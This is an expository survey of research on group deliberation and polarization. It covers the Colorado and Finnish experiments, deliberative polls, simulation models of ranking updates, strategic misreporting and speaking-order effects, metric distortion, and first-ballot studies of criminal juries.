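The largest changes in individual rankings may matter least for a group's decision. In a majority vote between the most equal and the most unequal division in one of these groups, the two poor members would usually vote for equality and the two rich members, before the chat, would usually have voted against it, so the median member would decide. The median member's ranking changed less than those of the rich members, but nearly all of that change remained after the move to a new group. The rich members' scores fell from 0.39 to 0.16 after the move, not far above the 0.08 where they started.

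## Like-minded groups in Colorado, 2005

Sunstein predicted group polarization, in which discussion moves a group further in the direction it already leans. This prediction matters most for groups of people who largely agree, such as party members or neighbours in a town with a strong political leaning. Many political discussions take place in such groups, whereas citizens' juries and deliberative polls bring together people who disagree.

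The best-known test took place in Colorado in 2005. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes how 63 citizens from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action (preferences for members of disadvantaged groups) and civil unions for same-sex couples. They talked only with people from their own town, and gave their opinions anonymously before and after the discussions.

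On all three issues, the people from Boulder became more liberal and the people from Colorado Springs became more conservative. In the working-paper version, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie add that the division between the two towns grew significantly, while opinions within each group became less diverse. If each of the six shifts had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all six going toward the town's political leaning would have been 1 in 64. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the same people answered all three questions.

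Answering the same questions twice probably doesn't explain the outward movement. It could explain part of the growing agreement within groups, since *Beyond Polarization* reports that variance also fell on nearly every question in the online forums' control groups. A more serious limitation is that no group mixed people from the two towns, so the experiment can't show whether people moved because they were among like-minded people or would have moved the same way in a mixed group.

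Sunstein (2009) uses the Colorado experiment as an example of group polarization, a much more general tendency that also affects economic decisions, opinions of neighbours and choices about what to eat. But Sunstein expects members to move towards the middle when a group contains two equally strong sides that listen to one another.

### Arguments and comparisons

Researchers usually explain group polarization in two ways. The first is the pool of arguments available to the group. Members of a group that leans towards the park mostly know arguments for it, but they don't all know the same ones, so when they talk, each hears new reasons for the view they already held.

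The second mechanism concerns how members compare themselves with others. Someone who wants to be seen as a good member of a liberal group may take a position slightly more liberal than the group's average. If several people do this, the average becomes more liberal, and anyone who wants to stay ahead of it has to move again. Members with unpopular views may also keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence also contributes to the first mechanism by keeping their arguments out of the pool.

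A small example shows how the first mechanism works. Anna, Ben and Clara are on a committee that must choose between a park, a library and a swimming pool. Each rates the park by starting at 5, adding one point for every argument they know for it and subtracting one for every argument they know against it.

| Member | Arguments known for the park | Argument known against it | Rating before | Rating after |
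|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | shade, play space | lost parking | 6 | 8 |
| Ben | play space, low upkeep | lost parking | 6 | 8 |
| Clara | shade, play space, site for a market | lost parking | 7 | 8 |

Between them, the members know four arguments for the park and one against, so once they have shared them all, each member rates the park 8. The average rises from 6.3 to 8, which is higher than anyone's starting rating. If the members had only compromised, nobody would have ended up above 7.

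The three people in the example hold a one-sided sample of the arguments that exist, even though every argument may be true and nobody has reasoned badly. Suppose David joins them, knowing no arguments for the park and five against it (the lost parking and four that the others have not heard). The full pool now contains four arguments for and five against, and the same process that made the like-minded group more enthusiastic brings everyone's rating to a lukewarm 4.

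The two mechanisms are hard to tell apart in an ordinary discussion because people reveal their positions when they give their arguments. Even the Lyon experiment on dividing money, which was designed to separate them, did so only tentatively. If the argument-pool explanation is right, new arguments should move people more than familiar ones, but the estimate for novelty in *Beyond Polarization* is too imprecise to test this.

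### Stronger opinions in the same order

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara also rate the library at 5 and the pool at 3, and the discussion changes neither rating. All three rank the options park, library, pool both before and after the discussion. The Kendall distance between each person's two rankings is 0, and so is the distance between the two group rankings. A study that collected only rankings would report no effect, although the average rating of the park rose by 1.7 points.

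In the group with David, by contrast, the park's rating falls to 4, just below the library's. Anna, Ben and Clara each swap the park and the library, while David, who first rated the park 0, moves it ahead of the pool. Each person's ranking changes by a Kendall distance of 1, and everyone now ranks the library first, the park second and the pool third.

The missing information can matter later. Suppose the like-minded committee hears two new arguments against the park the following week. Without the earlier discussion, Anna's and Ben's ratings of the park would fall from 6 to 4, and the library would become the majority's choice. After the discussion, everyone's rating falls from 8 to 6, and the park stays first. The discussion left the ranking unchanged but made the committee harder to persuade. To detect this, researchers need to ask how strongly people prefer one option to another, or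 how they would respond to a particular objection.

### Like-minded groups with discussion rules

An experiment in Finland tested whether like-minded groups still polarize when they follow the procedures of a citizens' forum. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, surveyed residents of the Turku region about immigration. They combined the answers to 14 questions into a score from 0 (most opposed) to 14 (most in favour) and left out people near the middle. They then randomly assigned volunteers from each side to like-minded groups, mixed groups or a control group.

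In the spring of 2012, 207 people took part in ten groups that favoured immigration, five that opposed it and eleven that were mixed. Most groups had eight members, and each mixed group had four from each side. Participants heard a short factual briefing and then talked for about four hours, including lunch. Moderators read out rules about respecting others' opinions, giving reasons and staying open to other views. They stepped in if someone dominated the discussion, withdrew or was disrespectful.

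| Participants | Score before | Score after | Change | Change compared with control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents, like-minded groups | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | +0.17 |
| Opponents, mixed groups | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | +1.30 |
| Opponents, control group | 4.21 | 4.70 | +0.50 | |
| Supporters, like-minded groups | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | +0.80 |
| Supporters, mixed groups | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | +0.45 |
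| Supporters, control group | 10.06 | 9.55 | −0.51 | |

(Some changes differ by 0.01 from the scores shown because of rounding.)

Opponents of immigration who talked only to one another became more favourable to it, the opposite of what happened in Colorado Springs. Three weeks later their average had risen further, to 6.15, and 16 of the 42 had crossed the midpoint of the scale. Supporters in like-minded groups became slightly more supportive. Grönlund and colleagues conclude that like-minded groups do not automatically polarize and that procedures may matter even more than members' initial views.

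The two sides of the control group moved towards each other by half a point each without any discussion. One likely reason is that the researchers had chosen people for their clear opinions, and some had given a more extreme answer than usual when they were selected. Compared with the control group, supporters in like-minded groups became 0.8 points more favourable. By the published significance levels, this is more than chance would explain, at least if members of the same group are treated as independent. Opponents in like-minded groups hardly differed from the control group.

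Similarly, the gap between the two sides' average scores narrowed by 1.8 points in the mixed groups, 1.0 in the control group and only 0.4 in the like-minded groups. The two sides therefore probably ended up further apart after talking among themselves than if they hadn't talked at all. The comparison is rough, since the groups started from somewhat different scores and 159 of the 366 people invited stayed away. Among opponents, those who stayed away were more hostile to immigration than those who came.

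Even so, as Sunstein expects, people on both sides moved further towards their opponents in mixed groups than in like-minded ones. Nearly everyone also became more favourable to immigration. The briefing may have contributed to this shift. Participants certainly learned from the day, as the share of correct answers about immigration rose from 43% to 63%, but people who learned more did not change their opinions more. Social pressure to sound tolerant may also have played a part, as may the arguments themselves.

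The published version, *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, describes its aim as testing whether the norms and procedures of deliberation interfere with group polarization. That test requires a comparison with like-minded groups that talk without rules, and the experiment had none. The Finns who discussed immigration for four hours differed from the Coloradans who discussed civil unions in many ways besides the moderators, so the rules may not explain why the two experiments had different results.

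The Finnish results also show how a rank measure can give different results for the two sides. Suppose a score above the midpoint means a person would choose a more permissive policy over a more restrictive one. By the end of the day, 27 of the 86 opponents had reversed their ranking, and none of the 121 supporters had. Among supporters in like-minded groups, the average score rose, but the rank distance was zero for every person.

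Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, dispute the usual view that moderation is desirable and polarization is suspicious. In a Finnish deliberation experiment on immigration, they found no differences in social background, thinking or emotions between the people who became more extreme and those who became more moderate.

### Small groups in deliberative polls

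Deliberative polls provide much more evidence about groups with mixed opinions. In 21 of these polls, mostly in the United States and Britain, 372 small groups discussed a total of 139 issues, giving 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue. The group's average opinion moved towards the nearer end of the scale in only 45% of cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average movement was 0.022 away from that end. Opinions within groups became more alike in about 60% of cases, but only slightly.

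This happened even though people changed their opinions, with the average participant's answer moving by about a fifth of the length of the scale. Supporters of deliberative polling see the near-even split as a sign that participants were weighing the merits, because social pressure should push groups outwards much more often than inwards. A simpler possible explanation is that randomly formed groups usually contain people who know the arguments on both sides, so neither proposed cause of polarization would have much effect.

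The polls are therefore evidence against a general rule that any group with a slight leaning will move further in that direction. They provide little evidence about Boulder and Colorado Springs, where the discussion groups were far from random samples of the state.

### Tables of ten and the federal budget

Random assignment occasionally produces a like-minded group, which lets researchers study such groups when the members did not choose each other. On 26 June 2010, AmericaSpeaks held meetings in 19 cities, where nearly 3,000 people discussed reducing the US budget deficit. Within each city, participants were seated at random at tables of about ten, with a moderator, written rules and balanced reading material. By chance, some tables were much more liberal or conservative than others.

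Participants rated six proposals, such as raising taxes on the rich and cutting military spending, when they arrived and again at the end. They tended to move towards the views of the people at their table. The researchers then tested whether sitting with allies had an extra effect, which would make conservatives respond more and more strongly as their tables became more conservative, and liberals do the same at liberal tables. They found no such pattern, either here or at a 2007 event on health care in California. People who found the discussion informative also tended to accept some of the other side's proposals. Liberals among them moved towards spending cuts, and conservatives towards taxing the rich.

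The researchers see this as evidence against a law of group polarization, but their test for polarization is strict. Even a steady response means that a conservative seated with conservatives ended up to the right of a similar conservative seated with liberals. The absence of acceleration doesn't show whether the first moved right, as Sunstein would predict, or the second moved left.

### What separates the two sets of results

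*Deliberation and polarization* (2023), a review of 80 studies from several disciplines, counts 29 in which discussion increased polarization and 31 in which it reduced it. The rest found no clear effect. This near-even split changes when the studies are divided by design. The counts below are calculated from the review's percentages and leave out studies that combined both kinds of group or did not describe their groups.

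| Design | Studies | More polarization | Less polarization | No conclusive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 11 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Mixed groups | 42 | 11 | 23 | 8 |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 11 | 24 | 11 |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 14 | 4 | 7 |

Polarization is more common in like-minded groups and in unmoderated groups. The review also reports more polarization online than face to face, but the split among the 14 online studies was six to five, which doesn't show a pattern.

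These conditions tend to occur together. Political scientists usually study mixed groups with moderators and briefing materials, while social psychologists more often study short discussions without them. About 59% of the political science studies found less polarization, compared with 16% of the social psychology studies. The review divides the studies by one feature at a time, so it cannot show which feature is responsible for the difference. Researchers in each discipline may also find it easier to publish the result their colleagues expect.

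The evidence on group composition is better than the evidence on moderators, because the Finnish experiment assigned composition at random and kept everything else the same. The case for moderators rests mainly on comparisons between studies. A moderator may help by drawing out arguments that a one-sided group would neglect. But *Deliberation and polarization* points out that moderators may also convey what the organisers hope to find.

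Some of the disagreement is only about the meaning of "polarization". Many of the studies in the review use the word to mean that a group converges on one extreme, while others use it to mean that a group's members move apart. The Colorado groups converged on one extreme, so two researchers with the same data from Boulder could report opposite results about whether the groups polarized.

The task may also matter. Deliberative polls ask for no joint decision and discourage shows of hands, so participants have less reason to side with an emerging majority. Juries and committees have to decide together, and their members often learn early where everyone stands, so the weak polarization in deliberative polls may not carry over to them.

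## Simulated groups in which members move towards each speaker

In a computer simulation, a researcher can easily repeat a meeting and change only who speaks first, which is impossible with a real group. But the researcher has to assume how members react to one another.

Rad and Roy used a simulation to test the widely accepted view that discussion makes group rankings more coherent. Members announce their rankings one at a time without giving reasons, and after each announcement every listener can move towards the speaker's ranking. A round ends when everyone has spoken once, and most groups stop changing after about three rounds.

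### How a listener moves

Suppose a member with ranking r hears a speaker announce ranking s, and gives the speaker's view a weight w between 0 and 1. The member then adopts the ranking x that minimises

√(w · d(s, x)² + (1 − w) · d(r, x)²),

where d is a rank distance. Squaring the distances makes large gaps count for more, so listeners tend to compromise. Without it, a listener who gave the speaker less than half the weight would never move.

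For example, suppose the listener ranks the library (A), the park (B) and the pool (C) in the order ABC, and the speaker announces BCA. The two rankings are four half-flips apart on the Kemeny-Snell distance. Of the 13 possible rankings, including those with ties, only five lie on the way from one to the other, counting these two, and the best choice is always one of the five. The last two columns give the weighted sum of squares before the square root is taken.

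| Ranking adopted | Distance from own | Distance from speaker's | Sum if w = 0.5 | Sum if w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC (no change) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| A and B tied, then C | 1 | 3 | 5 | **2.6** |
| BAC | 2 | 2 | **4** | 4 |
| B, then A and C tied | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7.4 |
| BCA | 4 | 0 | 8 | 12.8 |

A listener who gives both views equal weight moves halfway, to BAC. One who gives the speaker a weight of 0.2 only stops preferring the library to the park. If the weight is below one-eighth, the listener does not move.

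### Fewer cycles, or more

Rad and Roy found that discussion in their model tends to bring groups closer to "single-plateaued" preferences. These are like single-peaked preferences but allow ties, for example between two neighbouring favourites, and they also prevent majority cycles. In later simulations, Rafiee Rad and colleagues measured proximity to single-plateauedness in the same way as S and found that it rose with all three distances they tried. But proximity to strict single-peakedness fell with the Cook-Seiford and Duddy-Piggins distances, which lead listeners to adopt more ties.

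The second finding is that discussion tends to create incoherent group rankings when members strongly favour their own opinions, which contradicts the received view that discussion removes them. Sahrani replicated this with 51 members, three options and no ties. With the Kemeny-Snell distance, groups that started without cycles developed them when members gave their own view a weight between about 0.73 and 0.85.

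An example with three members explains how this can happen. One ranks ABC and two rank CBA, so the group ranking is CBA. Everyone gives their own view a weight of 0.8, and the ABC member speaks first. The other two are three swaps away, and the formula moves each of them by one swap, to either BCA or CAB. These are equally good compromises, so each member picks one at random. Half the time they pick different ones, and the group is left with ABC, BCA and CAB, which form a majority cycle. Nothing said afterwards can break the cycle, because at this weight members move only when they hear their own ranking exactly reversed. (In the last column of the table, once ties are ruled out, the best choice is to stay at ABC.)

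By this reasoning, the trouble should occur at own-view weights between 0.75 and 0.83, close to the range Sahrani found. Below 0.75, members also move towards speakers who are two swaps away, and the group gathers around one ranking or two neighbouring ones. Nobody moves at weights above 0.83. With the Cook-Seiford and Duddy-Piggins distances, nobody moves between 0.75 and 0.83 either, because those measures assign the same distance to two swaps as to a full reversal.

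This stubbornness is strange because members ignore people who partly disagree with them and move only towards someone who disagrees about everything. Other modellers assume the opposite. In *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model of preference*, Columbu, De Martino and Giansanti (2007) let members influence one another only if their rankings are less than a set distance apart. *Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections* (2023) similarly limits how distant a view listeners will consider. Sahrani's cycles therefore give little reason to expect stubborn members to make a real committee incoherent.

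### The advantage of speaking first

Anchoring occurs when people who speak early have more influence than those who speak later. Psychologists usually attribute it to errors in reasoning, such as adjusting too little after hearing a first estimate. Rafiee Rad and colleagues asked whether it would also occur among simulated members who make no such errors.

The researchers simulated about 75,000 discussions in groups of 3 to 99. Each member started with a random ranking of three options and a random weight between 0 and 1, which every listener applied to that member's announcements. They then checked whose initial ranking was nearest to the group's final ranking, counting ties.

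| Member | Nearest in groups of three | Nearest in large groups |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks first, without the highest weight | 54% | 35–37% |
| Has the highest weight, but does not speak first | 64% | about 8% |
| Neither | 25% | about 8% |

In large groups, 8% is roughly what chance would produce, since about one member in 13 starts with any given ranking. High weight is a greater advantage than speaking first in groups of three, but in groups of seven the figure for the member with the highest weight falls to 32%, below the first speaker's. The advantage of speaking early also shrinks quickly from one speaker to the next. In groups of 51, the first speaker's initial ranking is closer to the outcome than the last speaker's by 22% of the largest possible distance. This difference is 11% for the second speaker, 5% for the third, and less than 2% for the fourth.

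The first speaker has this advantage because only they announce an unaltered opinion. The second speaker has already moved towards the first by the time they speak, and the third has moved twice. Changing the speaking order in later rounds would do little to help, because everyone else has moved towards the first speaker by then.

If members wrote down their rankings beforehand and read them out, the same formula would tend to favour the last speaker, since each new announcement reduces the weight of earlier ones. As another remedy, Rafiee Rad and colleagues suggest dividing members into small groups and reshuffling them after each round.

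The advantage of speaking first depends on how readily members defer. With the Duddy-Piggins distance, if the first speaker's weight is above seven-eighths, every listener immediately adopts that speaker's ranking. The program draws weights evenly between 0 and 1, so the first speech should settle about one discussion in eight. When Rafiee Rad and colleagues required members to give their own view at least half the weight, the average advantage of speaking first fell from 22% of the largest possible distance to 5%.

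The simulations therefore show that anchoring can occur without errors in reasoning, but they do not measure how strong it is in real meetings. Rafiee Rad and colleagues expect anchoring to persist if members exchange reasons, because the first reasons might carry more weight than later ones. But a late speaker with a decisive fact, such as that the site for the park floods every spring, could change everyone's mind. In the model, late speakers have often given up their own view before they speak. Researchers could measure the effect in real committees by randomizing the speaking order and collecting secret rankings before and after the discussion.

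Proximity to single-plateauedness was 0.23 higher in discussions where the first speaker's ranking was nearest to the outcome. A group can become more coherent just by anchoring on the first speaker, which strengthens the objection that imitation might explain some of the rise in S in deliberative polls.

### Averaging opinions

An older model, published by the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974, uses numerical opinions instead of rankings. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of all members' opinions, including their own. The weights represent how much each person trusts the others.

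Suppose Anna rates the park 2 and Ben rates it 8. In each round, Anna gives her own rating three-quarters of the weight and Ben's one-quarter, while Ben weights both equally. After one round, Anna's rating is 3.5 and Ben's is 5. After two rounds the ratings are about 3.9 and 4.3, and eventually both reach 4. The result is closer to Anna's starting point because she gives Ben's rating less weight than he gives hers. Neither gains by speaking first, since both update at the same time.

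If each person's opinion reaches everyone else, even indirectly, and people keep some trust in themselves, the whole group ends up with the same opinion. An average also cannot lie outside the range of the opinions averaged, so the model cannot produce group polarization of the kind seen in Boulder and Colorado Springs.

Sahrani adapted DeGroot's model and compared it with data from America in One Room, using the 247 participants who answered every question. When Sahrani sorted them into ten groups by their initial policy scores, the model predicted the groups' average scores fairly well for the first three or four rounds, but produced too much agreement after that.

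The assumption that nobody changed gave better predictions for individuals than the model did at any stage. The model also predicted that liberals would move most, but conservatives did, and it predicted changes in the wrong direction on the environment and foreign policy. Sahrani concludes that the model is too simple to explain how individuals change their opinions. Even its success with the group averages is weak evidence for the model, because Sahrani used the same data to choose its settings and to test it.

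### Exaggeration and control of the agenda

These models usually assume that members announce their real opinions. But a member who knows how the others will react may do better by announcing something else.

Suppose Anna ranks the options library, park, pool, and the other four members of her committee rank them park, library, pool. Everyone gives their own view a weight of 0.6 and the speaker's a weight of 0.4, and nobody may tie options. If Anna announces her real ranking, the others are one swap away and stay where they are, so the park wins. If she instead announces library, pool, park, they are two swaps away and move one swap towards her, to library, park, pool, which is Anna's real ranking.

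The example follows Sahrani's proof that members of Rad and Roy's simulated groups can gain by misreporting, with slightly different weights. Sahrani also proves a more general result using a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. The theorem covers any rule that always picks a single winner and under which any of three or more options could win. Such a rule either gives one person all the power or sometimes lets people gain by misreporting their preferences. If a discussion turns each starting profile into a definite final one, then the discussion and the vote that follows together form a rule that picks a winner from the members' starting rankings. The theorem therefore applies to the whole process, however the discussion works.

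In a real discussion, someone would probably ask Anna why she puts the park last, and she would need a convincing answer. Sahrani accepts that dishonest members may have less influence because they argue less well for views they do not hold. A model without arguments leaves out this obstacle, so it probably makes misreporting look easier than it is.

The person who runs a meeting can influence its outcome through the speaking order, without saying anything false. *Social Influence in Legal Deliberations* (Fershtman and Segal, 2021) models juries and parole boards whose members have the same evidence but weigh it differently. Each member's final position depends on their own initial leaning and the positions they have heard. Members are sincere, and the organiser knows their leanings when choosing who speaks first, second and so on.

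Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. Each speaker in turn moves halfway from their own rating to the average of the ratings they have heard.

| Speaking order | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Clara, Anna, Ben | 5 | 5.75 | 8 |
| Clara, Ben, Anna | 4.6 | 6.5 | 8 |

When the proposal needs unanimous support and members vote for anything they rate above 4.8, it passes only if Anna speaks second, because she then hears Clara's enthusiasm before Ben can weaken it. When the proposal needs a majority and the threshold is 6, it passes only if Ben speaks second, before he has heard Anna's doubts. Fershtman and Segal prove that, for a broad class of influence rules, these are the best orders for an organiser who shares Clara's view.

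Who attends the discussion can also affect the decision. A chair who wants a three-member parole board to release as many prisoners as possible should insist that the strictest member attends if release requires unanimity, since the others may soften that member's view. If a majority is enough, the chair should let the strictest member vote by post, so that the other two do not hear the case against release.

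Replacing a keen supporter of a proposal with a lukewarm one may also cause the proposal to lose its majority, because the new member does less to win over the doubters. All these results depend on how strongly members influence one another, so a chair would need to know that as well as everyone's initial leanings.

### Better decisions without changed minds

Some theorists assume that nobody's preferences change and ask whether discussion still improves a group's decision. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (Goel, Goyal and Munagala, 2025) represents people and options as points in a space, where each person prefers closer options. The best option is the one with the smallest total distance from everyone. A voting rule uses only people's rankings of the options, not the distances, so it may choose a worse one. The rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the total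 distance for the option it chooses to the total for the best option.

Suppose the park and the library are two units apart. Of 100 residents, 51 are almost halfway between them but lean slightly towards the park, and the other 49 are at the library's position. The park wins the vote by 51 to 49, although the residents' total distance from it is about 149, compared with about 51 from the library. The ratio is about 2.9, and it approaches 3 as the vote gets closer to a tie. Without discussion, no voting rule that uses only rankings and no randomness can guarantee a ratio below 3.

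Suppose that randomly chosen groups of three discuss the two options, and each group picks the one with the smaller total distance from its members. A group with even one library enthusiast will choose the library, because its near-indifferent members hardly mind. Only groups drawn entirely from the 51 near-indifferent residents, about 13% of all groups, will choose the park. The library therefore wins easily, although no one's ranking has changed. A study that measured only changes in individual rankings would find a rank distance of zero and miss the effect on the decision.

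With more options, Goel and colleagues have groups compare two at a time and choose the option that wins the most contests. They prove that the distortion is at most 2.78 for groups of three, compared with 5 for the same voting rule without discussion. The distortion approaches the ideal value of 1 as the groups get larger.

In *Deliberation via Matching*, Munagala, Ye and Zhang (2026) need only conversations between two people. For each pair of options, they match people who disagree and combine the results of their conversations with everyone's individual votes. This method guarantees a distortion of at most 3, while rules based only on pairwise votes cannot guarantee less than 3.11 without discussion. They explicitly assume that preferences stay the same, and the conversations only reveal how strongly people feel.

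Both papers assume that groups use this information well, so that nearly indifferent members give way and nobody exaggerates how much they care, as Anna did in the committee. The theorems show how much a group could gain from such conversations, but not whether real groups behave this way.

Goel and colleagues also consider a less reliable kind of discussion, in which a group chooses an option with probability proportional to the total strength of feeling among its supporters. With groups of four, this guarantees a distortion of at most 1.91, whereas no voting rule without discussion, even a randomized one, can guarantee less than 2.11. They point out that the same formula fits two explanations. In one, members switch sides with a probability that depends on how strongly the other side feels, and the group then follows a randomly chosen member. In the other, nobody switches, but people who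 care more speak up more and are more likely to get their way. Both would produce the same group decisions, so a researcher would need members' private rankings from before and after the discussion to tell them apart.

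## Criminal juries and the first ballot

Researchers usually cannot watch real juries deliberate, so they rely on what jurors remember. In a criminal trial, the options are normally just guilty and not guilty, so the Kendall distance between a juror's rankings before and after discussion is either 0 or 1. In most American felony trials, twelve jurors must reach a unanimous verdict. If they can't agree, the jury is "hung" and the trial ends without a verdict. Jurors often vote several times during deliberation, and researchers usually treat the first ballot as the jury's starting profile.

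### The 225 juries of Kalven and Zeisel

The lawyer Harry Kalven and the social scientist Hans Zeisel published *The American Jury* in 1966. Much of the book rests on a survey in which judges reported on 3,576 trials, but the evidence about first ballots comes from interviews with jurors in 225 trials in two city courts. Kalven and Zeisel asked these jurors about their first ballot and final decision, then reconstructed each jury's first vote from the answers (Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2003, *The Hung Jury*). Researchers on the same University of Chicago project had recorded several real deliberations in 1955, but the resulting outcry led the federal government and most states to ban access to jury rooms (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001, *Jury Decision Making*).

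The results, which Solomon (1983) analyses in *Jury Size and Jury Verdicts*, were as follows:

| Guilty votes on first ballot | Juries | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 43 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 to 11 | 105 | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| 6 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 to 5 | 41 | 2% | 91% | 7% |
| 0 | 26 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Researchers often summarise this by saying that the first-ballot majority won over 90% of the time. That figure includes the 69 juries that were unanimous from the start. Of the 146 juries that began with a majority and a minority, about 87% reached the majority's verdict, about 4% reached the minority's, and about 9% hung.

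Kalven and Zeisel also wrote that the minority reverses the majority in "roughly one case in ten", a line that Justice William Douglas quoted in a 1972 Supreme Court dissent. Their table shows reversals in only about one in 25 divided juries. Including hung juries, where the minority prevented a verdict, raises the figure to about one in eight.

These numbers depend on jurors' memories. Jurors who knew the verdict was guilty may have remembered the first ballot as more favourable to conviction than it was, which would make the first majority look more powerful.

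### Later evidence from real trials

The National Center for State Courts surveyed jurors, judges and lawyers in 382 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C., in 2000 and 2001. The full report is *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (2002), by Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues. Jurors again had to recall their votes, but they answered in writing, and 92% of them responded.

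Of 89 juries with a strong first-ballot majority for conviction, 11 acquitted (12%). Of 71 with a strong majority for acquittal, three convicted (4%). *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) uses the same survey and defines a strong majority as at least eight votes out of twelve. It reports that 89% of strong majorities for conviction and 87% of those for acquittal prevailed. These figures don't quite match the earlier counts, so the reversal rates could be wrong by a few percentage points. Even so, minorities prevailed more often than in Kalven and Zeisel's sample, at least when they favoured acquittal.

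Among juries closely divided on the first ballot, 80% still reached a verdict. In these cases the first ballot is a weak predictor of the outcome, and at least five jurors had to change their votes.

### Social decision schemes

In 1973 the psychologist James Davis introduced social decision schemes, which predict a group's decision from its members' initial preferences, without using anything they say during deliberation. For each possible split, a scheme gives the probability of each outcome. A jury of twelve can start with anything from 0 to 12 votes for guilty, so its scheme is a table with 13 columns and a row each for conviction, acquittal and a hung jury.

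Suppose that each of twelve jurors independently leans towards guilty with probability 0.6. The probability that exactly k of them do so is

C(12, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(12−k),

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of twelve. Adding the probabilities for 7 to 12 jurors shows that a guilty majority forms in about 67% of juries. About 18% are tied, and about 16% have a majority for acquittal. The verdicts then depend on the scheme:

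| Scheme | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority wins, and ties go either way equally often | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Eight or more guilty votes lead to conviction, and anything else to acquittal | 44% | 56% | 0% |
| The majority's chance of winning equals its share of the votes | 57% | 25% | 18% |

Solomon takes the third scheme from Davis. A lone dissenter always gives way. With other uneven splits, if the majority doesn't win, the jury is equally likely to return the minority's verdict or to hang. An evenly split jury convicts half the time, acquits a quarter of the time and hangs a quarter of the time.

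The first scheme turns a 60% leaning among jurors into a 75% conviction rate, so discussion appears to amplify the initial leaning even though the calculation doesn't model any arguments. The second scheme reverses the leaning. Predicting the verdict therefore requires knowing both the jurors' initial views and how juries turn those views into decisions.

The assumption that jurors lean independently is unrealistic, because they have all watched the same trial. Under that assumption, about one jury in 450 in the example would be unanimous on the first ballot, but nearly a third of Kalven and Zeisel's juries were. Solomon accounts for the shared evidence by supposing that it justifies conviction in 69% of trials and that each juror votes correctly with probability 0.88, whichever way it points. After slight adjustments to Davis's scheme, the model predicts 64.2% convictions, 30.2% acquittals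 and 5.6% hung juries. The actual figures in the survey of judges were 64.2%, 30.3% and 5.5%.

The researchers adjusted the scheme to improve that close fit, which makes it weaker evidence. The model also describes first ballots badly. It predicts a tie in only about one jury in 800, but ten of the 225 juries tied. Some trials are much closer than others, and a single figure for jurors' accuracy cannot represent that.

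### The advantage of arguing for acquittal

Most evidence about particular splits comes from mock juries, whose members read about or watch a simulated trial. Devine and colleagues combined many such studies with a few of real juries. For some of the splits in twelve-person juries, they found:

| First split, guilty to not guilty | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–2 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
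| 9–3 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| 8–4 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 7–5 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| 6–6 | 9 | 15 | 14 |
| 5–7 | 1 | 14 | 6 |
| 4–8 | 0 | 13 | 6 |
| 3–9 | 0 | 12 | 1 |

A majority of eight jurors usually won when it favoured acquittal but usually did not when it favoured conviction. MacCoun and Kerr (1988) found the same asymmetry in an earlier analysis of 12 studies, where initial two-thirds majorities succeeded 94% of the time for acquittal and 67% of the time for conviction. A likely reason is that the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a juror who favours acquittal needs to give the others only one good reason to doubt, while one who favours conviction has to remove every serious doubt.

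Real juries may not share this leaning. Five of Kalven and Zeisel's ten tied juries convicted, as did 71% of the 24 tied juries in a later interview study by Sandys and Dillehay. In the National Center's survey, strong majorities for conviction lost more often than strong majorities for acquittal (12% versus 4%), but the difference could be due to chance. Mock juries also hang far more often than real ones, partly because experimenters often limit deliberation time and the verdicts have no real consequences. Their results are better evidence that outcomes can depend on which side has the majority than of the size of the advantage in real trials.

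### Does a predictable verdict make talk idle?

Kalven and Zeisel concluded from the first ballots that deliberation "brings out the picture, but the outcome is pre-determined" (quoted in Waters and Hans). This assumes that the first ballot recorded what jurors thought before they spoke to one another.

The first ballot often doesn't show what jurors thought before deliberating. In the National Center's survey, only about two in ten jurors said their jury voted at the start. Another four in ten said it voted early in deliberations, and the remaining four in ten said it voted in the middle or later. Before that vote, an argument might already have turned a six-to-six jury into a ten-to-two jury, and the researcher would credit the verdict to the ten-to-two split. A better test would be to ask jurors for their private verdicts before they enter the jury room.

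In the same survey, about 20% of jurors said they began to lean towards a verdict only during deliberations, and 24% said they changed their minds then. The jurors were recalling a gradual process, so the exact shares are doubtful, but their answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that they had all made up their minds before deliberating.

A second difficulty is that the evidence at trial affects both the first ballot and the verdict. The evidence is the main determinant of verdicts in criminal trials, according to the research reviewed in *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials* (Garvey, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2004). If a video shows the defendant committing the crime, most jurors will vote guilty on the first ballot, and the jury will convict after any sensible discussion. The first ballot will match the verdict without having caused it.

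A verdict could depend on what jurors said even if first ballots predicted verdicts almost perfectly. A jury that convicts, as its first ballot predicted, might have acquitted if someone had pointed out that the eyewitness could not have seen the defendant's face, just as the town committee would have dropped the park if the engineer had warned of floods.

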